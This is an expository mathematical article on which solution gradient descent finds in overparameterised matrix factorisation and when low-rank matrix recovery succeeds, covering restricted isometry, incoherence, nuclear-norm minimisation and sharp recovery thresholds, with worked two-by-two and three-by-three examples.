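# Which solution gradient descent finds in overparameterised matrix factorisation, and when the true low-rank matrix is recovered

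## The problem: many factorisations fit the same measurements

Low-rank matrix recovery means reconstructing a matrix from fewer linear measurements than it has entries, assuming its rank is small. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns, so every column of a low-rank matrix is a mixture of the same few patterns. A standard example is a table of film ratings, with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Most of the ratings are missing, but if people's tastes depend on only a few factors, the complete table has low rank, and the known ratings may be enough to work out the rest. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Chi, Lu and Chen, 2018) surveys this problem and related ones, such as reconstructing a specimen from X-ray intensities.

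A common method writes the unknown matrix as a product of two factor matrices and adjusts the factors by gradient descent. This often recovers the unknown matrix even when the factors are big enough to represent any matrix, so that nothing in the procedure explicitly favours low rank. Theorists care about this case partly because a product of two matrices is also a neural network with two linear layers. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, studied it as a first step towards explaining why networks with more parameters than data still generalise.

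### Measurements, rank and norms

Let M be the true matrix, with d1 rows, d2 columns and rank r*. An observer does not have M, only m numbers about it:

b_i = ⟨A_i, M⟩, for i = 1, …, m.

Each A_i is a known matrix of the same shape as M, and the inner product ⟨A_i, M⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The measurement map A sends any matrix X to the list of m numbers ⟨A_i, X⟩, so b = A(M), with no noise in this basic version. If the A_i are general matrices, typically with independent Gaussian entries, the task is called matrix sensing. If each A_i has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each measurement reveals one entry of M, and the task is called matrix completion. In *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, Candès and Recht (2008) asked whether we can fill in the unseen entries given m entries picked uniformly at random.

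The usual measures of a matrix's size or complexity are functions of its singular values. Any matrix X has a decomposition X = PΣQ^T in which P and Q have orthonormal columns (length one, mutually perpendicular) and Σ is diagonal with positive entries σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ …, the nonzero singular values. The rank of X is the number of these values. The Frobenius norm ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X. The nuclear norm ‖X‖_nuc is their sum. For a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning a symmetric one with no negative eigenvalue, the singular values are the eigenvalues, so the nuclear norm is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries.

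In *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2008) compare the rank of a matrix to the number of nonzero entries in a vector, and the nuclear norm to the sum of the entries' absolute values. They also point out that finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies a set of linear equations is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method for it in general, whereas the nuclear norm is convex and standard software can minimise it. For this reason, researchers have long used the nuclear norm as a substitute for rank.

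How many measurements should be enough? To build a matrix of rank r*, choose r* independent columns freely, which takes r* times d1 numbers. Every other column is a combination of those, so each of the remaining d2 − r* columns takes r* coefficients. The total is

r*(d1 + d2 − r*)

degrees of freedom. With fewer entries than that, as *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) notes for square matrices, infinitely many matrices of rank at most r* can agree with the data, and exact recovery is hopeless. With more, M may well be the only matrix of such low rank that fits.

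Many matrices other than M also fit the measurements. The condition A(X) = b is a set of m linear equations in d1 d2 unknowns, so its solutions form a flat space of dimension at least d1 d2 − m. In a simulation from *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (McRae and Zhang, 2026), the true matrix is 50 by 51 with rank 2, so it has 198 degrees of freedom. The simulation uses 475 Gaussian measurements, more than twice that number, but the matrix has 2,550 entries. The matrices that reproduce all 475 measurements exactly therefore form a space of at least 2,075 dimensions.

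### Gradient descent on the factors

Now write the candidate as X = UV^T, where U is d1 by r, V is d2 by r, and r is the search rank. The factored squared loss is

f(U, V) = ½ ‖A(UV^T) − b‖².

If r is smaller than both dimensions, this form rules out every matrix of rank above r. Choosing r = r* would be natural, but McRae and Zhang remark that people often do not know r* and pick a larger value to be safe. The factorisation is then overparameterised. In the 50 by 51 example, r = 2 gives 202 variables and r = 50 gives 5,050. With r = 50, the product can be any 50 by 51 matrix, so the factorisation no longer constrains the rank, and exactly the same matrices fit the measurements as in the original linear equations.

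To write the gradient, collect the errors into one matrix,

G = Σ_i (⟨A_i, UV^T⟩ − b_i) A_i.

Gradient descent with step size η repeats the updates

U ← U − η G V and V ← V − η G^T U,

usually from random factors of some small size α. (The size cannot be zero, because both gradients vanish when U and V do.) Letting the step size shrink to nothing gives gradient flow, the differential equations dU/dt = −GV and dV/dt = −G^T U, which are easier to analyse and which gradient descent with small steps follows closely.

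For comparison, gradient descent on X itself, without factors, uses the update X ← X − ηG, where G is always a linear combination of the measurement matrices A_i. Starting from X = 0, every iterate is therefore also a linear combination of the A_i. Suppose the process ends at an X that fits the data, and let Y be any other matrix that fits. The difference D = Y − X has ⟨A_i, D⟩ = 0 for every i, so D is perpendicular to X, and by Pythagoras ‖Y‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖D‖_F². So X has the smallest Frobenius norm of all the solutions. Gunasekar and colleagues use this argument as a warm-up. Nothing in the loss penalises the Frobenius norm, so this result comes from the starting point and the update rule. It is an example of implicit bias, a training method's tendency towards some of the solutions that fit the data over others, with no term in the loss to account for it.

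This bias is useless for matrix completion because it fills every missing entry with zero. Gradient descent behaves differently on the factored problem. Gunasekar and colleagues took 300 random measurements of a 50 by 50 positive semidefinite matrix of rank 2 and ran gradient descent on a full-size factor. When they started close to zero and took small steps, they got a good reconstruction without a rank limit, a penalty or early stopping. Starting further from zero or changing the step size led to different solutions.

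### Balanced factors and the symmetric case

There is a second kind of ambiguity, on top of the many matrices X that fit. Each X has infinitely many factorisations, because for any invertible r by r matrix H

(UH)(VH^{-T})^T = UV^T,

where H^{-T} is the transpose of the inverse of H. This does not affect which matrix comes out, but it matters for how gradient descent moves. One can multiply U by a thousand and divide V by a thousand without changing the fit, and near such a lopsided pair a tiny change in V, now the small factor, changes the gradient enormously.

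Factors with U^T U = V^T V are called balanced. A common way to limit imbalance is to add a multiple of ‖U^T U − V^T V‖_F² to the loss. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing*, analyse gradient descent with this penalty. Under gradient flow, U^T U − V^T V stays constant even without the penalty, because U^T U and V^T V have the same derivative, −V^T G^T U − U^T G V. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove this for any two consecutive linear layers. If the initial factors have size α, the difference starts at order α² and stays there while the factors grow to the size of the solution. With finite steps the difference can drift, but for the fully observed problem Du and colleagues show that it remains small if the step sizes shrink at a suitable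 rate.

Much of the theory deals only with symmetric products UU^T, but the general product UV^T can be reduced to this case. Stacking U on top of V gives a tall matrix W, and WW^T is a positive semidefinite matrix of size d1 + d2 with UU^T and VV^T in its diagonal blocks and UV^T and its transpose in the off-diagonal blocks. Measurement matrices with ½A_i and ½A_i^T in the off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere give the same measurements of WW^T as the A_i give of UV^T. The variables and the loss are unchanged, so the gradient flow is also unchanged. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) uses this reduction to justify studying only the symmetric problem.

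The new measurements do not depend on the diagonal blocks, so a matrix whose nonzero entries all lie in those blocks has measurements of zero. A theorem about symmetric sensing therefore does not apply directly to the stacked problem if it assumes that no nonzero low-rank matrix has measurements of zero.

In the symmetric case the flow of the product has a compact form. Take the loss ¼‖A(UU^T) − b‖² with symmetric A_i, so that dU/dt = −GU. Then X = UU^T satisfies

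dX/dt = −GX − XG.

The equation now involves only X, not the factor U. Gradient flow directly on X would have been dX/dt = −G. The extra multiplication by X means that X hardly changes at first in directions where it is nearly zero, and changes faster in directions where it has already grown. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep-learning theory, describes this as a change of geometry, in which the set of solutions stays the same but the search runs through factor space.

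### The nuclear norm as a cost of factors

Adding up the squares of all the entries in U and V is the most obvious way to measure how large the factors are. It turns out to be the nuclear norm in disguise. For every X of rank at most r,

‖X‖_nuc = min ½ (‖U‖_F² + ‖V‖_F²), over all U and V with UV^T = X.

Recht and colleagues prove this through the duality theory of semidefinite programs, but a direct argument is short. Take any factorisation X = UV^T and the singular value decomposition X = PΣQ^T. Because P and Q have orthonormal columns,

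Σ = P^T X Q = (P^T U)(Q^T V)^T.

The nuclear norm is the trace of Σ, and the trace of the right-hand side is the inner product ⟨P^T U, Q^T V⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ‖P^T U‖_F ‖Q^T V‖_F. Multiplying by P^T or Q^T cannot lengthen a column, so the bound is at most ‖U‖_F ‖V‖_F, and the product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares. No factorisation, then, costs less than ‖X‖_nuc. The choice U = PΣ^{1/2}, V = QΣ^{1/2}, with columns of zeros to fill up the width r, costs exactly that much, since each factor's squared Frobenius norm is the trace of Σ. ∎

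These factors with the smallest sum of squared norms are balanced, and conversely, any balanced factors minimise that sum. Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery* that balanced factors share their singular values and their right singular vectors. If S is the diagonal matrix of those singular values, then the singular values of UV^T are the diagonal entries of S², and half the sum of the squared norms of U and V is the trace of S², which is the nuclear norm of UV^T.

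So a balanced pair of factors has the smallest sum of squared entries of any pair with the same product. This does not mean that the product has a small nuclear norm compared with other matrices that fit the data. Gradient flow from a small start keeps the factors nearly balanced throughout, so their sum of squared entries stays nearly proportional to the nuclear norm of their current product. This would hold even if the flow were heading for a solution with a very large nuclear norm.

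### A two-by-two example

The smallest interesting completion problem has one missing entry. Let the first row be (1, 2) and the second row (2, x), with x unobserved:

X = [1 2; 2 x].

The matrix has four entries but only three measurements, so the solutions form a line, one for each value of x. A rank-1 matrix of this size has 1 × (2 + 2 − 1) = 3 degrees of freedom, so by the count above there are just enough measurements.

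The squared Frobenius norm is 1 + 4 + 4 + x² = 9 + x², which is smallest at x = 0. Gradient descent on X from zero also gives x = 0, because its updates never change the missing entry.

The completed matrix has determinant x − 4, so it has rank 1 when x = 4, where the second row is twice the first, and rank 2 for every other x.

The nuclear norm takes one more step. For a 2 by 2 matrix, the squares of the two singular values add up to ‖X‖_F² and their product is the absolute value of the determinant, so

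(σ1 + σ2)² = 9 + x² + 2|x − 4|.

When x is at most 4, the right-hand side equals 16 + (x − 1)². When x is at least 4, it equals (x + 1)², which is at least 25. The minimum is at x = 1, where the nuclear norm is 4. The singular values there are 3 and 1, so this solution has rank 2. The rank-1 completion has a single nonzero singular value of 5. In terms of factors, two columns contributing 3 and 1 give a smaller total than one column contributing 5.

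| Criterion | x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Frobenius norm | 0 | 3 | 4.12 | 2 |
| Smallest nuclear norm | 1 | 3.16 | 4 | 2 |
| Lowest rank | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

*Stable rank one matrix completion is solved by two rounds* (2018) gives another 2 by 2 example, with one very large entry and one very small one, where minimising the nuclear norm fails to recover the rank-1 matrix.

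Small norm and low rank pick the same matrix if X must be positive semidefinite. The determinant then cannot be negative, so x ≥ 4, and the trace 1 + x is smallest at x = 4. The constraint rules out the x = 1 solution, whose eigenvalues are 3 and −1. It therefore matters whether one fits these three numbers with UU^T, which can only produce positive semidefinite matrices, or with UV^T. Stacking U and V into W does not remove the difference, because although the 4 by 4 matrix WW^T is positive semidefinite, X is only its off-diagonal block and may still have a negative eigenvalue.

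Other criteria give other values of x. The flattest pair of factors U and V, the one around which the loss curves least, has x = 2, for reasons given in the discussion of flat minima. Where gradient flow on the factors ends up is harder to determine, and is covered in the section on completion problems of this kind.

*Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) describes earlier accounts of the implicit bias in the general case as seemingly conflicting, with some favouring low nuclear norm and others low rank. In the example, minimising the nuclear norm gives x = 1 and minimising the rank gives x = 4. The correct value depends on the matrix that the three observed entries came from, not on the criterion or algorithm used to fill in the fourth. If that matrix has rank 1, then x = 4 is correct, but if it is the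 matrix with x = 1, a method that always finds the lowest rank gives the wrong answer.

That leaves two separate questions. Which of the matrices that fit the measurements does gradient descent on the factors find? And what conditions must the measurement map A and the true matrix M satisfy for that matrix to be M?

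## The restricted isometry property and which measurements have it

If the map A sends two different low-rank matrices to the same m numbers, no method can tell them apart from those numbers. A is linear, so A(X) − A(Y) = A(X − Y), and the difference of two matrices of rank at most r has rank at most 2r. So if A sends no nonzero matrix of rank at most 2r to zero, it gives different measurements for any two different matrices of rank at most r. Conditions on A therefore concern how it changes the length of low-rank matrices.

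### The constants grow with the order

For each whole number k, the restricted isometry constant δ_k is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_k) ‖X‖_F² ≤ ‖A(X)‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k) ‖X‖_F²

holds for every matrix X of rank at most k. With δ_k = 0 the map preserves the length of all these matrices exactly. With δ_k at 1 or above, the left-hand inequality is empty, since a squared length is never negative anyway. A map has the restricted isometry property at order k if δ_k lies below the threshold that the theorem in question requires.

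Recht and colleagues adapted this definition from the theory of sparse vectors, but used lengths instead of squared lengths. A constant of 0.1 in their version lets the squared length range from 0.81 to 1.21 times its original value, so the corresponding constant in the squared version can be as large as 0.21. Candès and Plan (2010) use squared lengths in *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery*, and much later work follows them.

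The constants can only grow with k, because the matrices of rank at most k are among those of rank at most k + 1. A small example from Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO*, shows how quickly this can happen. It takes 3 by 3 matrices and sets

A(X) = X + X_11 · diag(−2/3, 2/3, 2/3).

The output has nine numbers, and only the three diagonal ones differ from the entries of X. When one expands the square, the terms in X_11² cancel and leave

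‖A(X)‖² − ‖X‖_F² = (4/3) X_11 (X_22 + X_33).

Since 4|ab| is at most (|a| + |b|)², the right-hand side has absolute value at most ⅓ (|X_11| + |X_22 + X_33|)². The sum in brackets is the inner product of X with a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are ±1, so it is at most the nuclear norm of X. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the squared nuclear norm of a matrix of rank at most k is at most k times its squared Frobenius norm, so δ_k ≤ k/3.

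At k = 2 the bound is exact, so δ_2 = 2/3. Two matrices attain it. The squared length of diag(1, 1, 0) rises from 2 to 2 + 4/3, and that of diag(1, −1, 0) falls from 2 to 2 − 4/3. The bound of 1/3 at k = 1 is also exact, and a 2 by 2 block of ones padded with zeros attains it. At k = 3 the bound is slightly loose, and the true value is 2√2/3, attained at diag(√2, 1, 1).

One awkward feature of δ_k is that it depends on units. Doubling every measurement makes no difference to what one can recover, but it multiplies every squared length by four, so a map that preserved lengths perfectly now has δ_k = 3. McRae and Zhang avoid this with the restricted condition number κ_k, the largest value of ‖A(X)‖² divided by the smallest, over all X of rank at most k and Frobenius norm 1. Rescaling A leaves κ_k alone. Under the most favourable scaling,

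κ_k = (1 + δ_k)/(1 − δ_k),

so δ_k = 1/2 corresponds to κ_k = 3. Zhang's map already has that scaling:

| Order k | δ_k | κ_k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.943 | 34 |

Because of this growth, we cannot compare conditions at different orders by their thresholds alone. Zhang lists four conditions due to Mohan and Fazel, each sufficient for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover M: δ_{2r*} < 0.307, δ_{3r*} < 0.4721, δ_{4r*} < 0.558 and δ_{5r*} < 0.607. The last has the largest threshold, but a map with δ_{2r*} = 0.3 and every later constant above 0.65 satisfies only the first. A map whose constants all equal 0.5 satisfies only the last two. Neither map is better in general, and the sharp thresholds for convex recovery also vary with k.

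### Uniqueness without a method

A very weak condition already makes M the only low-rank solution. Suppose M has rank at most r and δ_{2r} < 1. Then, as Recht and colleagues prove, no other matrix of rank at most r fits the measurements. If X were one, Z = X − M would be a nonzero matrix of rank at most 2r with A(Z) = 0, and

0 = ‖A(Z)‖² ≥ (1 − δ_{2r}) ‖Z‖_F² > 0,

which is impossible. ∎

Up to rescaling, δ_{2r} < 1 means only that A sends no nonzero matrix of rank at most 2r to zero. Eldar, Needell and Plan (2011), in *Unicity conditions for low-rank matrix recovery*, show that for n by n matrices 4nr − 4r² random measurements achieve this with probability one. This is the number of degrees of freedom of a matrix of rank 2r. Over the complex numbers, no smaller number works when r is at most n/2, according to *Signal Recovery on Algebraic Varieties Using Linear Samples* (2025). Eldar and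 colleagues also show that 2nr − r² + 1 random measurements are enough to identify one fixed matrix of rank r, rather than every such matrix with the same map. For a 50 by 50 matrix of rank 2, the two numbers are 384 and 197.

The proof shows that M is the lowest-rank solution but gives no way to find it. Rank minimisation is NP-hard, and the exact algorithms that Recht and colleagues knew of take at least doubly exponential time. They write that even checking a condition such as δ_{2r*} < 1 for a given map is at least as hard as solving the rank problem. The condition also does not rule out solutions of higher rank, which full-width factors can represent.

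### What Gaussian measurements cost

Let every entry of every A_i be an independent Gaussian number with variance 1/m. For one fixed X, each measurement is then Gaussian with variance ‖X‖_F²/m, so ‖A(X)‖² equals ‖X‖_F² on average. The chance that it misses by more than a fraction t is at most

2 exp(−(m/2)(t²/2 − t³/3)).

Bounding δ_k is difficult because it concerns infinitely many matrices at once. Candès and Plan handle this with a covering argument. They choose a finite set of matrices of rank at most k and norm 1, called a net, so that every other such matrix lies within a distance ε of a member. By covering the three parts of the singular value decomposition separately, they construct a net with at most (9/ε)^{k(d1+d2+1)} members. The probability that A badly distorts at least one member is at most the size of the net times the probability for a single matrix. The logarithm of the net's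 size grows like k(d1 + d2), while the probability for a single matrix shrinks exponentially in m, so the product is tiny when m is a large enough multiple of k(d1 + d2).

The next step extends the bound from the net to all matrices of rank at most k. If X lies within ε of a member of the net, their difference has rank at most 2k and splits into two perpendicular pieces, each of rank at most k. Let s be the largest factor by which A stretches any matrix of rank at most k. Then A maps the difference to a vector of length at most √2 ε s, so s is at most the largest stretch on the net plus √2 ε s. For small ε, s is therefore close to 1. Subtracting √2 ε s from the smallest stretch on the net gives the lower bound.

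This improved on the result of Recht and colleagues, whose proof needed an extra factor of log(d1 d2). McRae and Zhang also give the dependence on the constant, showing that m of order k(d1 + d2)/δ_k² is enough. Order k(d1 + d2) is also necessary. Matrices whose nonzero entries all lie in k chosen rows have rank at most k and form a linear space of dimension k d2. With fewer than k d2 measurements, every linear map sends some nonzero matrix in this space to zero.

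The constants hidden in "of order" are large. Suppose the true rank is 2 and we require δ_4 ≤ 1/2, or equivalently κ_4 ≤ 3. On matrices confined to four rows or four columns, A acts as a Gaussian matrix with m rows and 4d columns, where d is the larger dimension. Its squared singular values range from about (1 − √(4d/m))² to about (1 + √(4d/m))². The ratio of the largest to the smallest falls to 3 only when m is about 13.9 times 4d, so at least about 56d measurements are necessary.

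*Stable low-rank matrix recovery via null space properties* (2015) gives a bound that helps estimate how many measurements are enough. The largest inner product between a standard Gaussian matrix and a unit-norm matrix of rank at most k is on average at most w = √k (√d1 + √d2). By standard comparison inequalities, ‖A(X)‖ then lies roughly between 1 − w/√m and 1 + w/√m for all such X. The last column below uses Candès and Plan's constants and shows where their bound on the failure probability for the net first drops below 1.

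| Size | Entries | Necessary m | Sufficient m, from w | Covering bound starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 by 51 | 2,550 | 2,840 | 11,250 | 145,000 |
| 1,000 by 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 55,700 | 223,000 | 2,840,000 |

For the 50 by 51 matrix, even the necessary number of measurements exceeds the number of entries, so one could measure every entry directly instead. The simulation by McRae and Zhang with 475 measurements has κ_4 of at least about 23, which puts δ_4 above 0.9 under any scaling. Theorems that require δ_4 < 1/2 therefore do not cover experiments of this size. These theorems become useful for large matrices, because the number of measurements needed grows with the side length, while the number of entries grows with its square.

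Recovery can succeed even when δ_4 is large. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) shows, without using restricted isometry, that 3r*(d1 + d2 − r*) + 1 Gaussian measurements are enough for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover a fixed matrix with high probability. That is 595 measurements in the 50 by 51 example.

The entries need not be Gaussian. Entries of ±1/√m with equal probability satisfy the same bound for a single matrix, and Recht and colleagues also allow a version in which two thirds of the entries are zero. All these maps use unstructured randomness, which takes a lot of memory to store. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *ROP*, estimate that the Gaussian measurement matrices for a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of rank 10 would take at least 45 terabytes.

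### Rank-one measurements

Cai and Zhang propose measurement matrices of the form A_i = a_i b_i^T, where a_i and b_i are random vectors. Each measurement is a_i^T M b_i and requires storing only d1 + d2 numbers. These measurements don't satisfy the usual restricted isometry property, even for rank-1 matrices, unless the number of measurements m is comparable to d1 d2.

The reason is that each A_i is itself a rank-one matrix, so the map can be tested on it. Suppose the matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, the vectors are standard Gaussian and m = 20,000. Let X be A_1 divided by its Frobenius norm, which is about √(d1 d2) = 1,000. The first measurement of X is then about 1,000, and its square adds about 50 to the average of the squared measurements, which should be near 1 for a fixed X of norm 1. With the optimal order of measurements, r*(d1 + d2), the excess grows as the matrix gets larger.

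Averaging absolute values instead of squares removes most of the trouble. The same large measurement adds only 1,000/20,000 = 0.05 to the average absolute value, and the other measurements average about 0.64. Cai and Zhang therefore require constants C_1 and C_2 such that

C_1 ‖X‖_F ≤ (1/m) Σ_i |⟨A_i, X⟩| ≤ C_2 ‖X‖_F

for every X of rank at most k. They call this restricted uniform boundedness, and they prove that Gaussian rank-one measurements satisfy it with high probability once m exceeds a constant times k(d1 + d2). The uniqueness proof carries over unchanged, since it uses only the lower bound, at order 2r. Ding and colleagues treat the two versions side by side, as ℓ2/ℓ2 and ℓ1/ℓ2 restricted isometry.

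The factored loss is still squared, however, so an absolute-value condition does not directly apply to it. *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements* (McRae, 2026) keeps the squares and weakens the upper bound by requiring it only on the tangent space at M, which consists of the matrices LM + MR^T for arbitrary square matrices L and R. A random A_i does not lie in that space, so it can no longer serve as the counterexample that breaks the usual property. The lower bound is still required for differences X − M where X has rank at most r. These conditions are enough to control the local minima of the factored problem, but the proof requires the two bounds to be closer together than theorems based on the usual property do.

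### Completion and incoherence

In matrix completion the measurement matrices also have rank one, but averaging does not restore the restricted isometry property. A matrix whose only nonzero entry lies at an unobserved position has rank 1, and A maps it to zero, so δ_1 is at least 1 and κ_1 is infinite. This holds even if only one entry is unobserved.

In the two-by-two example, the offending matrix is [0 0; 0 1], yet the rank-1 completion, x = 4, is unique. If the three observed entries had all been zero, every x would have given a matrix of rank at most 1. Whether the data determine the answer therefore depends on M as well as on A, which is why, as *An overview of low-rank matrix recovery from incomplete observations* (2016) notes, guarantees for all low-rank matrices at once are no longer possible.

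Candès and Recht make the point with a large matrix that has a single 1 in one corner. Someone who sees a random 90% of its entries will see nothing but zeros 10% of the time. To exclude such cases they require the singular vectors of M to be spread out. Let P be the matrix of left singular vectors of M, with d1 rows and r* orthonormal columns. The squared lengths of its rows add up to r*, so on average they are r*/d1. The coherence of the column space is the largest of them divided by this average:

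μ = (d1/r*) · max_i ‖row i of P‖².

The coherence of the column space is 1 if all rows of P are equally long, and it reaches its maximum, d1/r*, if the column space contains a coordinate vector, as it does for the matrix with a single 1. The coherence of the row space is defined in the same way, with Q and d2 in place of P and d1. A matrix is incoherent if both numbers are small. Candès and Recht also require that no entry of PQ^T exceed μ_1 √(r*/(d1 d2)) in absolute value, for some moderate μ_1. In the two-by-two problem, the completion with x = 4 has a column space spanned by (1, 2), whose coherence is 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. The column space of [0 0; 0 1] has the maximum coherence, 2.

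If no entry in a row of M is observed, no method can recover that row, even if M has rank 1 and is perfectly incoherent. When positions are chosen at random, it takes on the order of d log d samples to observe an entry in every row and column of a d by d matrix, so sampling entries requires a logarithmic factor that Gaussian sensing does not.

In matrix completion, incoherence replaces restricted isometry, but it constrains only M, not the other candidate matrices. McRae notes that it guarantees the upper bound on the tangent space, but the lower bound can still fail unless X is also incoherent. For example, changing one unobserved entry of M by any amount gives a matrix that fits the data exactly and has rank at most r* + 1. So when the search rank exceeds r*, the factored loss is zero at infinitely many wrong matrices, however incoherent M is.

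## When minimising the nuclear norm recovers the true matrix

If gradient descent on the factors always ended at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the recovery theorems for nuclear-norm minimisation would also apply to it. Whether it ends there is a separate question. Nuclear-norm minimisation has the more complete theory, with exact thresholds, and serves as a benchmark for the factored problem.

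### Why the nuclear norm stands in for rank

The operator norm ‖X‖_op is the largest singular value of X, so ‖X‖_nuc is at most rank(X) times ‖X‖_op. Among matrices with operator norm at most 1, the nuclear norm therefore never exceeds the rank. It is the largest convex function with this property, which makes it the convex envelope of the rank on that set.

To see this, let g be any convex function that stays below the rank there, and let X have singular values σ_i between 0 and 1. Go through the singular directions of X independently, keeping the i-th with probability σ_i and giving it the singular value 1, and dropping it otherwise. The average of the resulting random matrix is X, and its average rank is the sum of the σ_i. Since g is convex, g(X) is at most the average of g, which is at most the average rank, which is ‖X‖_nuc. ∎

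The bound on the operator norm is necessary. Over all matrices, the rank is at most the smaller dimension, so any convex function that never exceeds the rank is bounded above and therefore constant.

The convex programme is then

minimise ‖X‖_nuc subject to A(X) = b.

One can check a proposed answer without solving the programme. Let X = PΣQ^T fit the measurements. As Recht and colleagues explain, X is a minimiser if some combination of the measurement matrices has the form

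Σ_i z_i A_i = PQ^T + W,

where the rows and columns of W are perpendicular to those of X and ‖W‖_op ≤ 1. The combination has the same inner product, Σ_i z_i b_i, with every matrix that fits. For X this number equals ‖X‖_nuc. For any other solution Y it is at most ‖Y‖_nuc, because the combination has operator norm 1. So no solution has a smaller nuclear norm than X. Such a combination is often called a dual certificate.

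In the two-by-two example, the measurement matrices can be combined to give any matrix with a zero in the lower right corner. At x = 1, PQ^T is [0 1; 1 0], which has that zero, so W = 0 works. At x = 4, PQ^T is [1 2; 2 4]/5, and W must be a multiple c of [4 −2; −2 1]/5. Making the lower right entry of PQ^T + W zero requires c = −4, but the bound on W restricts c to values between −1 and 1, so the rank-1 completion has no certificate.

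### The first theorem and its proof

Recht and colleagues proved that if δ_{5r*} < 1/10, the programme returns every M of rank r* exactly. They define δ_{5r*} using lengths. If it is defined using squared lengths instead, the same proof works for δ_{5r*} < 1/5.

Let X̂ be a minimiser and R = X̂ − M its error. In bases made from the singular vectors of M, the two matrices have the block forms

M = [Σ 0; 0 0] and R = [R11 R12; R21 R22],

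where Σ is r* by r*. Call the part of R with blocks R11, R12 and R21 the head, R_0, and the part with only R22 the tail, R_c. The head is a matrix with r* nonzero rows plus one with r* nonzero columns, so its rank is at most 2r*. The tail can have any rank.

The next step uses the fact that X̂ has the smallest nuclear norm. M and the tail have perpendicular rows and perpendicular columns, so their nuclear norms add up. By the triangle inequality,

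‖M‖_nuc ≥ ‖M + R_0 + R_c‖_nuc ≥ ‖M‖_nuc + ‖R_c‖_nuc − ‖R_0‖_nuc,

and hence ‖R_c‖_nuc ≤ ‖R_0‖_nuc. The tail may spread over many directions, but its total is no larger than that of the head.

Restricted isometry applies only to matrices of low rank, so the proof cuts the tail into pieces. R_1 contains its 3r* largest singular values, R_2 the next 3r*, and so on. Every singular value in one piece is at most the average of those in the piece before, which gives ‖R_{j+1}‖_F ≤ ‖R_j‖_nuc/√(3r*). Adding these up,

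Σ_{j≥2} ‖R_j‖_F ≤ ‖R_c‖_nuc/√(3r*) ≤ ‖R_0‖_nuc/√(3r*) ≤ √(2/3) ‖R_0‖_F,

where the last step uses the fact that R_0 has rank at most 2r*.

Both X̂ and M fit the data, so A(R) = 0, and A(R_0 + R_1) is minus the sum of the later A(R_j). The matrix R_0 + R_1 has rank at most 5r*. Writing δ for δ_{5r*},

√(1 − δ) ‖R_0‖_F ≤ ‖A(R_0 + R_1)‖ ≤ √(1 + δ) · √(2/3) ‖R_0‖_F.

If δ < 1/5, the factor on the left is larger than the one on the right. This forces R_0 = 0, and then R_c = 0 as well. ∎

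The proof shows that an error which does not increase the nuclear norm must be close to low rank, and A cannot send such a matrix to zero. Oymak, Mohan and colleagues (2011), in *A Simplified Approach to Recovery Conditions for Low Rank Matrices*, use an exact version of this idea. The programme recovers every matrix of rank at most r* if and only if

σ_1(Z) + … + σ_{r*}(Z) < σ_{r*+1}(Z) + σ_{r*+2}(Z) + …

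for every nonzero Z with A(Z) = 0. To see that the condition is necessary, suppose some Z violates it. Let M be minus the part of Z with the r* largest singular values. Then M + Z is the rest of Z, which has the same measurements as M and a nuclear norm no larger.

The condition is also sufficient because of the inequality

‖X − Y‖_nuc ≥ Σ_i |σ_i(X) − σ_i(Y)|.

Applied to M + R, the inequality shows that if adding an error R does not raise the nuclear norm, the singular values of R beyond the r*-th sum to no more than the first r* do. So the head can consist of the top r* singular directions of R, instead of a block of rank 2r*. Oymak and colleagues use the same inequality to transfer results from sparse vectors to matrices. Any restricted isometry condition that guarantees recovery of all vectors with k nonzero entries by minimising the sum of absolute values also guarantees recovery of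 all matrices of rank k by minimising the nuclear norm.

### The sharp thresholds

After 2008 the thresholds rose steadily. Candès and Plan needed δ_{4r*} < √2 − 1, about 0.414. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sharp RIP Bound for Sparse Signal and Low-Rank Matrix Recovery*, proved that δ_{r*} < 1/3 is enough and that no larger constant works at that order. In a second paper, Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, settled all orders from 4r*/3 upwards and conjectured the answer for lower ones. Zhang and Li (2018), in *A Proof of Conjecture on Restricted Isometry Property Constants*, proved the conjecture. With t = k/r* and k at least 2, nuclear-norm minimisation recovers every matrix of rank r* if

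δ_k < √((t − 1)/t) when t ≥ 4/3, or δ_k < t/(4 − t) when t < 4/3.

Meeting the condition at a single order is enough. The last column below uses the earlier calculation to give the number of measurements below which a large Gaussian map cannot meet the condition, even after the best rescaling. Here d is the larger dimension.

| Order k | Threshold for δ_k | Equivalent κ_k | Gaussian measurements needed |
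|---|---|---|---|
| r* | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 2 | 34 r*d |
| 4r*/3 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 3 | 18.6 r*d |
| 2r* | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | 5.83 | 11.7 r*d |
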